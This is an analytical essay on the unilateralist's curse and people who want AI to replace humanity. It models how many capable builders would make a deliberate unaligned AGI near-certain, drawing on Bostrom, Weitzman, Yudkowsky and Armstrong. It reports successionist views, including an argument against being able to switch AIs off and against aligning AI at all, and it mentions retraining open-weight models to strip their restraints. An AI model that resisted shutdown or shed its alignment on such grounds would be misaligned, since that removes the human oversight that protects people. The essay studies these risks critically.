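# The unilateralist's curse and builders who would deliberately create unaligned AGI

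## The question and the ideas it rests on

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take an action too often when each member can decide to take it alone. The member who judges the action most favourably goes ahead, even if everyone else holds back. The idea comes from philosophy, where the usual examples are leaked secrets, risky research and the release of new organisms. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because some people believe AI should replace humanity, and because the cost of building powerful AI may fall far enough for small groups to afford it.

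Suppose the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) does fall that far. An AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. How many people would have to want humanity replaced before at least one of them almost certainly builds an AGI that deliberately does not serve human interests? If the number is small, persuading nearly everyone to hold back will not be enough to prevent this.

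### The curse in everyday terms

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their opening examples, a sports team plans a surprise birthday party for its coach. One player decides that the coach would have more fun knowing in advance and reveals the plan. This spoils the surprise, even though all the other players disagree and have kept the secret. The player means no harm, but he values the surprise differently from his teammates, and his judgment alone is enough to end it.

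"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses the introduction of rabbits to Australia as its historical example. In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have imported them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought in a dozen or two from England. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and would give him "a touch of home" and something to hunt. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. If other landowners had considered importing rabbits and decided against it, their restraint did not prevent the damage.

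In both cases the most favourable opinion in the group decides whether the group acts, regardless of the average opinion. A group can therefore judge correctly on average and still act wrongly. Each additional person able to act makes this more likely, because that person might badly overrate the idea. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action, though even a reversible mistake takes effort to fix.

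The account of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone wants the common good and that the problem arises only from errors of judgement about what would promote it. Someone who wants humanity replaced may simply have a different goal rather than be making such an error, so we need a separate argument to show that the curse applies to him at all.

### AGI, alignment and open weights

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) defines it as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans. The definition above, "nearly all intellectual work", is slightly looser, which avoids a dispute over whether one persistent gap in a system's abilities disqualifies it.

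An AGI is aligned if its builders have made it pursue human interests, or at least accept human correction, and unaligned otherwise. Some writers define the word by results instead. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism posted in June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. This makes "unaligned" and "catastrophic" nearly synonymous. Defining the word by how the AGI was built leaves room for one that has no regard for people but does them little harm, perhaps because it lacks the means or because other systems hold it in check.

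Yudkowsky also thinks that builders will get an unaligned AGI unless they succeed at the very difficult work of aligning it. If he is right, someone who wants an unaligned AGI can skip that work and needs only the skill to build AGI.

A builder who wants to create unaligned AGI may not have to start from scratch. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it, including by training it further to weaken the restraints its developer put in.

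### Successionism in its holders' words

Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, even if humans disappear. The label is recent, but Tegmark traces the view back to the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*.

The best-known exchange on the subject was between the Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, at a party in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Tegmark, who was there, reports that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page sometimes responded by accusing Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he ranked some forms of life lower because they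 were made of silicon. Tegmark does not report Page saying that he wanted people gone, or what Page would have accepted if his optimism had proved mistaken.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, has gone further and made succession the goal. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, he describes a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". In his invitation to a symposium on the subject, he described the event as being about a "posthuman transition", not an AGI that forever serves as a tool.

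Faggella held another symposium in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel (2026) reports in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether people should stand in the way of a better carrier. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that human extinction would be acceptable because AI systems learn from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them. She describes successionists as believing that AI "is our rightful heir" and that it is wrong even to align AI with human values.

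Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2025, expressed similar opinions in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He compared AIs to children, and suggested that no parent would want a button for switching a child off. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers one explanation of why AI builders in particular might come to think this way. They need a way to live with the dangers of their work, and while most settle for "it's better if the good guys develop AGI", a few will find it easier to decide that humanity's replacement would be no tragedy. If that is right, the view will be more common among people able to build AGI than among the public.

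Not everyone who looks forward to a posthuman future is a successionist in this sense. The transhumanists Samuel met at the symposium want to enhance human beings and keep some version of them going. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026), a critic of the whole outlook, distinguishes people who want autonomous machines to displace humanity from people who want to merge with machines or upload their own minds. Torres argues that both programmes end with the extinction of the biological species, so the narrower label is misleading. But the two groups differ greatly in what they would build. Someone who hopes to be uploaded needs an AGI that will help upload him, so he has a strong reason to want it aligned, at least with himself.

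Faggella's word "worthy" narrows the group further, because a worthy successor has to merit the role. In *Joscha Bach*, the notes to an episode of his podcast, he speaks of intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Someone who took that condition seriously would not be satisfied with just any capable machine that ignored human wishes. A reader's comment under *Alignment and Succession*, a forum post critical of the ideology, gives a still more specific version, in which copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus replace every human. That reader would presumably object to most other replacements.

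Public remarks are also hard to interpret. On 5 October 2026 Musk, who had argued the human side in Napa, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main one.) Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took him to mean that machines should replace humanity. He might equally have meant that humanity could be proud of such a descendant while continuing to exist.

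None of the people named here has announced a plan to build an unaligned AGI. The term *successionist builder* refers to someone who would act on the view by building one, and a person can hold the view without ever doing so.

### The proliferation argument

Writers on AI risk had a reason to worry about the number of builders long before anyone counted successionists. The proliferation argument holds that AGI will spread to more and more builders, so someone must prevent unsafe builds as well as build one safely. Yudkowsky's list contains an influential statement of this argument, roughly as follows.

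1. The chips that AI runs on are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them.
2. So the ability to build a world-destroying AGI spreads. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer has it, five others will have it too, and that ever weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power will follow.
3. If all the powerful actors agree to refrain, they only buy time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth.
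4. If a careful developer builds something too weak to be dangerous, that does not help either. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarks, and building one does not stop the next laboratory.
5. The danger therefore ends only when something prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

Yudkowsky concludes from the last step that the first careful builders must use their own AGI to stop the rest, in what he calls a pivotal act. The earlier steps do not depend on that remedy. Their point is that the first careful builder does not end the danger, because less careful ones are coming.

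The figures in the second step are illustrative, and he does not derive them. The argument doesn't depend on exact figures, but it does require that the requirements for building AGI keep falling until quite weak actors can meet them. If they stopped falling at a level that only a few governments and large companies could meet, the number of builders would stay small enough that treaties and inspections might work.

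Yudkowsky has careless builders in mind. His main example is Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accuses of disdaining all talk of AGI safety, and he also imagines an eager open-source group. Either would cause destruction only by accident, and a careless builder can become more careful. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in 2026 Alexander Wang, the chief AI officer of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote on social media that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Someone who writes this at least wants what alignment research is trying to supply, though the warning doesn't prove that his engineering is careful.

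If the research succeeds, and alignment becomes easy, cheap and part of every standard toolkit, the careless builder is mostly safe. He adopts the method because it takes little money or effort and he does not want to die. The successionist builder has the same toolkit but declines to use it because he does not want an AGI that serves human interests, so making alignment even cheaper will not change his mind.

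Häggström (2024), a statistician who writes on AI risk, observes that most of Yudkowsky's list gives reasons to doubt either that people can solve the technical problem of alignment or that they can decide together not to build an AI that might wipe them out. Good news about either makes the other less critical. But a technical solution would not stop someone who deliberately builds an unaligned AGI, which leaves only the collective decision. Häggström describes that decision as largely a matter of curbing a race, and adds that believing in an agreement can help to bring it about. Racers may slow down once they trust their rivals to do the same, but a successionist builder is not racing anyone, so the assurance that everyone else has stopped gives him no reason to stop.

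One objection is that if alignment stays as hard as Yudkowsky believes, an accident will probably cause a catastrophe before any successionist can build an unaligned AGI on purpose. Careless builders surely outnumber deliberate ones, and large laboratories will have AGI years before it is cheap. The objection seems right, and it narrows the question. Deliberate builders matter most if the early systems were safe enough for AGI to become an ordinary, inexpensive technology.

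### Wanting, building and catastrophe

Somebody can want to build an unaligned AGI and never build one, and an unaligned AGI can be built without causing a catastrophe. People who discuss this danger often fail to distinguish between the desire to build one, the building of it, and the catastrophe.

Evidence about the first event is the easiest to find, but it is easy to overrate. The researcher who told Samuel that he was "okay with" human extinction was saying he could accept it, which is weaker than wanting it. Someone who did want it might still not spend years and a great deal of money trying to bring it about, despite the law and the opposition of almost everyone they know. Even a determined attempt could fail because the training doesn't work, the money runs out, or the police stop it.

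The opening question asks about the probability of the second event, a *deliberate unaligned build*. This happens if someone builds at least one working AGI within a stated period and makes it unaligned on purpose. "Near-certain" means a probability of at least 95 per cent. Neither a manifesto nor a careless laboratory's accident, however deadly, counts as a deliberate unaligned build.

Whether the third event follows depends on what the machine can do and what could stop it. Yudkowsky treats the step as practically automatic, but he has very powerful systems in mind. His examples of a dangerous level of intelligence include an AI that could design working nanotechnology and pay a stranger to assemble the ingredients, and an AI that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. An AGI that only matches skilled people at their work might be unable to do either. If it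 appeared late, it would also face many existing AGIs, most of them working for people who want to survive.

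## Whether the curse applies to people who want humanity replaced

How much of the unilateralist's curse applies to a successionist builder, whose aims differ from other people's, depends on the details of the model behind the curse.

### The model of honest error

The unilateralist's curse adapts a known problem with auctions, which economists call the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder gets it. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably overestimated and so pays too much. More bidders make this worse, since the highest estimate then tends to be further above the true value.

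Bostrom and colleagues replace the bidders with N agents, any one of whom can carry out some initiative alone. The initiative's true value for the common good, V*, may be negative, and nobody can observe it directly. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors. An agent acts if his estimate is above zero and holds back otherwise.

Suppose that V* is negative, so that the initiative ought not to happen. An agent wrongly acts if his error is greater than −V*, because that lifts his estimate above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. One agent then holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

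1 − F(−V*)^N.

In the worked example, errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so V* = −1 describes an act whose harm is about as large as a typical error in judging its value. Each agent has a 15.9 per cent chance of wrongly acting. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the number of agents grows.

| True value V* | Chance that one agent wrongly acts | Agents needed for 95 per cent |
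|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.159 | 18 |
| −2 | 0.023 | 131 |
| −3 | 0.0013 | about 2,200 |
| −4 | 0.00003 | about 95,000 |

The numbers in the last column rise steeply because large errors are rare. A mildly bad idea needs only a roomful of people before one of them mistakes it for a good one, while a terrible idea needs as many people as a small city. The number needed depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the errors. If everyone's errors were twice as large, an act at −2 would need only 18 agents instead of 131, the same number an act at −1 needs now. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that errors are likely to be large for rare disasters. There is little data on them, so people rely on models, and different models give very different answers.

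*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the published article, notes in a footnote to its proof that the curse disappears if errors have a maximum size and the harm of the act exceeds that maximum. In that case nobody ever makes a big enough mistake, however many agents there are. By ordinary standards the end of humanity is about as bad as an outcome can be, so it is reasonable to hope that nobody who cares about people could misjudge it badly enough to cause it on purpose. But a limit on honest error offers no protection from someone who sees the outcome clearly and wants it.

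### Error and difference in values

One historical case in the published article is an honest error by someone whose decisions changed with his view of the facts. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses up, so a chain reaction might produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, and Bostrom and his coauthors credit him with setting off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort, because he had come to believe he had overestimated the German threat.

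A successionist builder may have no mistake of this kind to correct. If someone proved to him that his AGI would end humanity, he might accept the proof and carry on, because he thinks that what comes afterwards is worth more. He is estimating a different quantity from the model's V*, one that gives less weight to the loss of human beings or more weight to the flourishing of machines, rather than estimating V* with an unlucky error. The table above doesn't describe him, because his chance of acting need not fall as the outcome gets worse for people.

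Arguments for succession often depend on values in this way. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that future AIs are literally humanity's descendants, because they inherit human culture and descent in the Darwinian sense does not require DNA. It concludes that they are the kind of descendant most worth indulging. A reader replies that people rarely care about descendants as such, and are attached instead to particular human beings and to humanity. The reader could agree with the paper on every fact about how AIs will inherit human culture and still disagree about whether to make way for them.

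Another model fits this sort of disagreement better. The economist Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studied a proposal to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. In his model each nation has its own preferred amount of cooling, and no nation is mistaken about anything. The particles are so cheap that any nation can add as many as it likes, and the others cannot easily undo the effect. The nation that wants the most cooling therefore adds particles until it is satisfied, so if the n nations prefer amounts x₁ to xₙ, the world gets the largest of them.

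Weitzman calls this nation the dominant free driver, by analogy with the free rider who leaves others to pay for a public good. The successionist builder would be a free driver of AGI. In Weitzman's model, as in the unilateralist's curse, the most willing actor decides for everyone. But the free driver acts because of what he wants, so better information would not stop him. The result also depends on the act being cheap and on others being unable to reverse it. If they could reverse it freely, Weitzman says, nations would keep undoing each other's work and never reach a settled outcome.

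The curse's assumption that errors are independent also fails to carry over, because values spread from person to person. If successionism spreads the way *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes, as a comfort to people worried about AI, successionists will cluster among people who read the same writers or work in the same places. A community of capable builders might then contain many successionists or none, so it would be misleading to treat each builder as an independent draw.

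Some people who want AI in charge do fit the original model. *Against Against Handover* distinguishes successionism from what it calls handoverism, the view that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve human interests better than human rulers do. A handoverist has the same aim as most other people. If he installs such a system and it harms people, he has made an honest mistake about V*, and every row of the table applies to him. But he wants an aligned system, so he would not deliberately build an unaligned one.

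### Which remedies could bind a successionist

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone who is acting for the common good and could act alone should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to follow it: talking the matter over, raising one's own threshold for acting, and deferring to a law or a vote.

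If the agents talk it over, sharing their data and reasoning before anyone acts, they could change a successionist's mind where his case rests on facts. For example, Faggella's image of humanity as a torch that carries the flame of consciousness only supports succession if AI systems can be conscious. Strong evidence that they cannot might sway someone who found the image persuasive. But Bostrom and colleagues concede that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing, and that those able to act may not be able to identify one another. A successionist builder also has a reason to stay out of the conversation, since anyone who learns of his plan may try to stop it.

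An agent can raise his threshold without talking to anybody. His decision only makes a difference if everyone else has held back, so he should ask how good the initiative is likely to be given that everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a case where the initiative's true value, V*, comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. A single agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1.

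*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives a simpler version of the same reasoning. An initiative is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agent receives a private hint that is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose five agents each follow their hints. If an agent with a favourable hint considers the case where the other four have not acted, he can infer that all four received unfavourable hints. The probability that the initiative is good is then less than 4 per cent, so he should hold back.

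But if every agent held back regardless of his hint, nobody could infer anything about the others' hints from their holding back, and each would again have reason to trust his own. The solution is for each agent to act on a favourable hint only some of the time, which with fifteen agents means about 15 per cent of the time. The probability that somebody carries out a bad initiative is then about 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if all fifteen simply followed their hints. A majority vote would reduce it to less than 2 per cent.

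These calculations treat other people's restraint as evidence about the thing the agent cares about. The working paper explicitly assumes that all agents "share a single utility function", meaning they rank outcomes in the same way. If a successionist sees a thousand capable people decline to build an unaligned AGI, he learns only that they care about human survival, which he already knew, so he has no reason to raise his threshold.

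A successionist should, however, pay attention to the restraint of other successionists. If several of them could have built a successor and chose not to, they may have seen that the available designs were unworthy or that the attempt would fail. Successionists share an aim and can misjudge whether a particular machine would serve it, so the curse in its strict form applies within their group. A successionist who understood this would be slower to build. His caution would protect humanity only by accident, because he would still want humanity replaced by a good successor.

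Under the last remedy, the agent keeps his own opinion but lets someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule removes the bias because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. They suggest three more practical rules. An agent can obey existing laws and customs that restrain people from acting alone. He can press for a majority vote among those able to act, and abide by the result. If no vote is possible, he can imagine one, and act only if he thinks it would pass. As an example of such restraint, they cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The suspension held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines.

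An enforced law can stop even a successionist who rejects its aims, whereas votes and customs work only on people willing to accept them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to be bound by a vote, while the fifth takes part but intends to go ahead regardless. They use the case to ask whether the fifth nation deserves a vote, but it also shows that the vote cannot stop that nation. Weitzman's own voting scheme includes an executive that would penalise nations that disobeyed. Any increase in cooling would need three-quarters of the votes in a world assembly, while a quarter would be enough to reduce it. He admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, partly because international votes have rarely been binding.

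Bostrom and colleagues observe that where no international law exists, deferring to national laws just moves the curse to the level of nations, because the nation that most favors an initiative is the one most likely to permit it. A builder who wants humanity replaced could look for such a nation and work there.

Voluntary restraint makes a group safe only if nearly everyone practises it. At V* = −1, a group of 18 agents is almost certain to produce a wrongful act. If 14 of them adopted a rule that stopped them from ever acting, the remaining four would still bring the probability to about 50 per cent. Successionists who ignored the rule would be even harder to offset, because other people's restraint does not make them less likely to act.

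### Successionists who act for the greater good

Force may not be the only thing that can restrain a successionist, because many successionists make moral claims rather than present their view as a private taste. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes Faggella as arguing that people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Samuel's account, which Torres quotes, also gives a moral reason, which is that AIs could become our moral superiors. Someone who thinks this way believes he is acting for the common good, and the principle of conformity is meant for exactly such people.

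A successionist who thinks that digital minds matter morally can also accept the working paper's definition of the common good as written. Bostrom and colleagues count the wellbeing of "all persons and other morally significant individuals", and they allow that some things may be valuable apart from anyone's wellbeing.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also discusses the bosses of a criminal cartel, any of whom could wreck it by pulling out. An outsider would say that the bosses care only about themselves, but they may believe that they serve the common good, and if so they might try to follow the principle and stay in. The cartel would then survive, which is bad for society, and the paper raises this as a difficulty for its own proposal. Among successionists, the same mechanism would be welcome. A successionist who sincerely believes that he is acting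 for everyone's sake may feel bound to defer to others, even if they reject his idea of the good.

Someone who wants humanity replaced may also have to treat his values as estimates. If he believes that moral questions have correct answers, he should regard everyone else as trying to find those answers too. When nearly all of them conclude that replacing humanity would be a disaster, he has to consider whether his own estimate has the largest error. The original model then applies to him, and he has good reason to raise his threshold for acting. If he instead takes his preference for machines to be simply what he cares about, other people's disagreement is no evidence against it. Whether he is making an error or just has different values therefore depends partly on what he thinks values are.

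A successionist who sincerely imagined a vote of the general public would expect to lose it heavily, so the principle would require him not to build. Faggella suggested as much at the New York symposium when he welcomed a critic to "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a copy of Samuel's article.

But Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote, and consider extending it from those able to act to everyone the act would affect. A successionist could reply that the act would affect future digital minds most, that they might vastly outnumber people, and that they would vote to exist. The principle doesn't specify whether merely possible beings count as voters, so someone who badly wanted to go ahead could find a version of it that permitted this.

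The principle would plausibly restrain some successionists, most likely those who argue their case in public and care about persuading others. It would not restrain those who do not think they owe anyone deference, and they are also the most likely to act alone. Moral appeals would therefore reduce the number of successionist builders mainly by removing the less dangerous ones.

### People who never acquire the means

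In discussing who should vote on an initiative, Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to carry it out only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote limited to those who can act would exclude these people and tilt towards approval.

The same process would skew any pool of AGI builders. Someone who thinks that AGI should not exist is less likely to spend ten years learning how to build it. The people who do learn will favour building it more than the public does, and perhaps favour succession more too. A survey of the general population could therefore understate how common successionism is among people with the skills to act on it.

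Something like this may already be happening at the leading companies. In notes on a podcast interview, Qureshi reports the guest's view that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs matter unusually much. She adds that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, while people admire founders who promise to automate all human labour. This is one observer's impression, and enthusiasm for automation is very different from wanting humanity gone, but it suggests that cautious people have a social reason to leave the field as well as any moral one.

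The effect should weaken as AGI gets cheaper to build. If building it takes years of training and a large laboratory, only people who set out to build it will be able to. If it takes an open-weight model and hardware that many firms own for other purposes, many people will be able to build it without having sought that ability. The group of people able to build AGI would then be larger, but its members' opinions would be closer to the public's. The share of successionists in the group might fall even as the number of successionists in it rose.

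### Institutions that already restrain lone actors

Armstrong, then at Oxford, accepts the article's argument in his reply, saying it "has the advantage of being true", but doubts how often it matters in practice. For example, it seems very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet with sulphate particles against the objections of the rest of the world, even though most cities could afford to and in theory it is almost certain that one eventually would. Countries have long experience of settling such matters through slow negotiation, which makes them share what they know about the drawbacks and benefits.

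Armstrong's second example is a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule, but the search also flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because a drug goes through many later stages whose only purpose is to find such dangers. This holds even though many others are running similar searches, which might seem to make the curse a reason to drop the molecule. Markets, courts and academia likewise have checks that let them make good use of people who are individually biased or overconfident.

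In both examples, other people have a chance to intervene, which may not be true when a successionist builds AGI. The drug researcher cannot get his molecule to patients without a company, a series of trials and a regulator, any of which could stop it. A city that tried to cool the planet would have to do so openly and keep at it for years. Weitzman notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about half a degree, but the effect wore off within a year or two. Other governments would have plenty of time to put pressure on the city. If AGI became cheap enough for a small group to build in private, nobody else would need to approve the project, and there might be little to see until it was finished.

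Armstrong makes three exceptions to his objection for cases of this kind. The first is rare disasters, which institutions are poorly prepared for because they learn from past problems. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, where scientists relied on internal reviews designed for ordinary experiments. The second is areas with weak regulation, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the third is new technologies that nobody has regulated yet. He names future AI as an example of all three. His objection therefore gives good reason to doubt that the curse operates everywhere, but much less reason to doubt that it applies to AGI.

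### The record of people who acted alone

The other main objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who defied those around them and whom later generations admire. They include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm; Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. According to this argument, fear of punishment, loyalty and conformism already hold most people back, so a general principle of conformity would only make progress harder.

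Bostrom and colleagues recognized the difficulty, writing that it is not at all clear that following the principle would have made things better historically. They give the awkward case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among them and, under the principle, kept quiet. The 2013 version also mentioned Galileo, who would seem to have been required by the principle to obey the Church.

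They offer several answers. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed. The group that should have decided on Ellsberg's leak may have included the American public and opponents of the war elsewhere, many of whom would have voted for it. The curse can also be real even if lone action has done good overall. Past societies may have been so deferential that an extra push towards independence brought them closer to the right balance. Removing that push would then have done harm, though it might do good in a society that is no longer so deferential.

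Petrov, Schindler and Tubman defied a state or an institution to save people, and a vote among everyone affected would probably have supported them. A successionist builder, by contrast, would be defying nearly everyone, including the people his machine would replace. He can claim popular support only by giving votes to beings that do not yet exist.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also makes an exception for dangerous technology. It argues that in areas such as weapons, people already understand the harm, and altruists acting alone play only a minor part. This may be true of weapons, but the argument assumes that understanding the harm deters altruists. A successionist may understand the harm and still think he is doing good.

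In the discussion underneath, one reader suggests that lone action is good "until it suddenly isn't", because new inventions might end human history. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. The fear is indeed old, but a good record cannot show that it is mistaken this time. In a passage of the working paper that does not appear in the published article, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that humanity's many acts of defiance may amount to a single large bet on science and innovation that happened to succeed. If so, the record is closer to one success than to thousands. That would be weak evidence even about the next scientific gamble, and weaker still about an act by someone who would accept the loss of humanity.

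## Calculating how many builders make one build near-certain

Five people could make a deliberate build of unaligned AGI near-certain if all five were committed to it and had the means to attempt it, and each had an even chance of success. It would take 29 people if each had a 10 per cent chance, and 299 at 1 per cent.

| Each committed builder's chance of success | Builders needed for a 50 per cent chance of at least one build | For 95 per cent | For 99 per cent |
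|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 per cent | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 per cent | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 per cent | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Even 2,995 people is a small group. But the table counts only people who are both committed to building an unaligned AGI and able to build one, and they may be very rare, because most people with either the desire or the ability will lack the other. To allow for this, the calculation has to start from everyone with the means to build an AGI and include the chance that each of them would try to build an unaligned one.

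### The chance that nobody succeeds

The easiest way to calculate the chance of at least one build is to work out the chance that every builder fails and subtract it from one. If each builder has an even chance of success, two builders both fail a quarter of the time, three all fail an eighth of the time, four a sixteenth, and five a thirty-second, or about 3 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore just under 94 per cent with four builders, which misses the 95 per cent mark, and about 97 per cent with five.

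The general formula needs three quantities and a stated period, such as ten years:

- N is the number of capable actors, meaning people or groups with the skill, computing power and access needed to build AGI.
- m is the share of them who would attempt a deliberate unaligned build within the period.
- s is the chance that an attempt yields a working system before it fails or somebody stops it.

A capable actor produces a deliberate unaligned build only if he tries and then succeeds, which has probability m × s, or ms. He fails to produce one with probability 1 − ms. If the actors are independent of one another, all N fail to produce one with probability (1 − ms)^N, so the probability of at least one deliberate unaligned build is

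1 − (1 − ms)^N.

Real builders would not be fully independent, because they would share tools, ideas and opponents, and the result needs correcting for that.

Bostrom and colleagues used this formula for the unilateralist's curse, but with the chance that an agent makes a large enough mistake in place of ms. Unlike that chance, ms need not shrink as the act becomes more harmful.

The period matters as much as the other inputs. More people will try within ten years than within one, so m has no meaning unless the period is stated. Two people who agree on everything else could reach answers that differ tenfold because one assumed a year and the other a decade.

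To find how many actors it takes to reach a chosen probability C, set the chance that everyone fails equal to 1 − C and solve for N:

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ms).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the answer is rounded up to a whole number. When ms is small, ln(1 − ms) is very close to −ms. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(0.01) is about −4.6, the number of builders needed is roughly 3/(ms) for 95 per cent and 4.6/(ms) for 99 per cent. For 95 per cent, the shortcut gives 300 instead of the exact 299 when ms is 1 in 100. It is less accurate when ms is large, giving 6 instead of 5 when ms is 1 in 2.

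Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many patients to recruit. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, a trial of a treatment for acute bronchitis, assumed that 6 per cent of patients would have an adverse reaction. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the formula gave 48.4 patients. Similarly, if 49 committed builders each had a 6 per cent chance of succeeding, a deliberate unaligned build would be near-certain.

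Statisticians also use the shortcut in reverse and call it the "rule of three". If an event has not happened in n trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its probability per trial is below 3/n. If 3,000 capable actors went ten years without a deliberate unaligned build, that would suggest an ms below 1 in 1,000 per decade. But an ms just under 1 in 1,000 would still be compatible with the record, and at that rate another 3,000 actors over another decade would make a build near-certain. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with another group of the same size, and even weaker evidence about what would happen with a much larger one. Years in which nobody was able to build AGI provide no evidence about ms.

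### From committed builders to capable actors

Once most capable actors decline to try, the number needed rises quickly.

| ms over the period | One way to arrive at it | Capable actors for 50 per cent | For 95 per cent | For 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 would try, 1 in 10 attempts succeeds | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 would try, 1 in 10 attempts succeeds | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
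| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 would try, 1 in 10 attempts succeeds | about 6,900 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 would try, 1 in 100 attempts succeeds | about 690,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

If only a few dozen laboratories can build AGI, the chance of a deliberate unaligned build is far below 95 per cent in every row. At an ms of 1 in 1,000, for example, 50 laboratories would together have about a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one. But if any competent programmer with a rented server can build AGI, there may be enough builders to reach 95 per cent even in the last row.

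The second and third rows both yield about 30 attempts, one from 3,000 capable actors of whom 1 in 100 tries, and the other from 30,000 of whom 1 in 1,000 tries. A rise in the number of capable actors increases the danger only to the extent that some of the newcomers would try.

The average number of builders needed is slightly higher when nobody knows exactly how many will try. Five builders who are certain to try, each with an even chance of success, are enough for a 95 per cent chance of at least one build. If instead 50 capable actors each have a 1 in 10 chance of trying, five will still try on average, but the chance of a build is only 92 per cent because sometimes only two or three try. Reaching 95 per cent takes 59 actors. The difference almost disappears when each attempt has a small chance of success.

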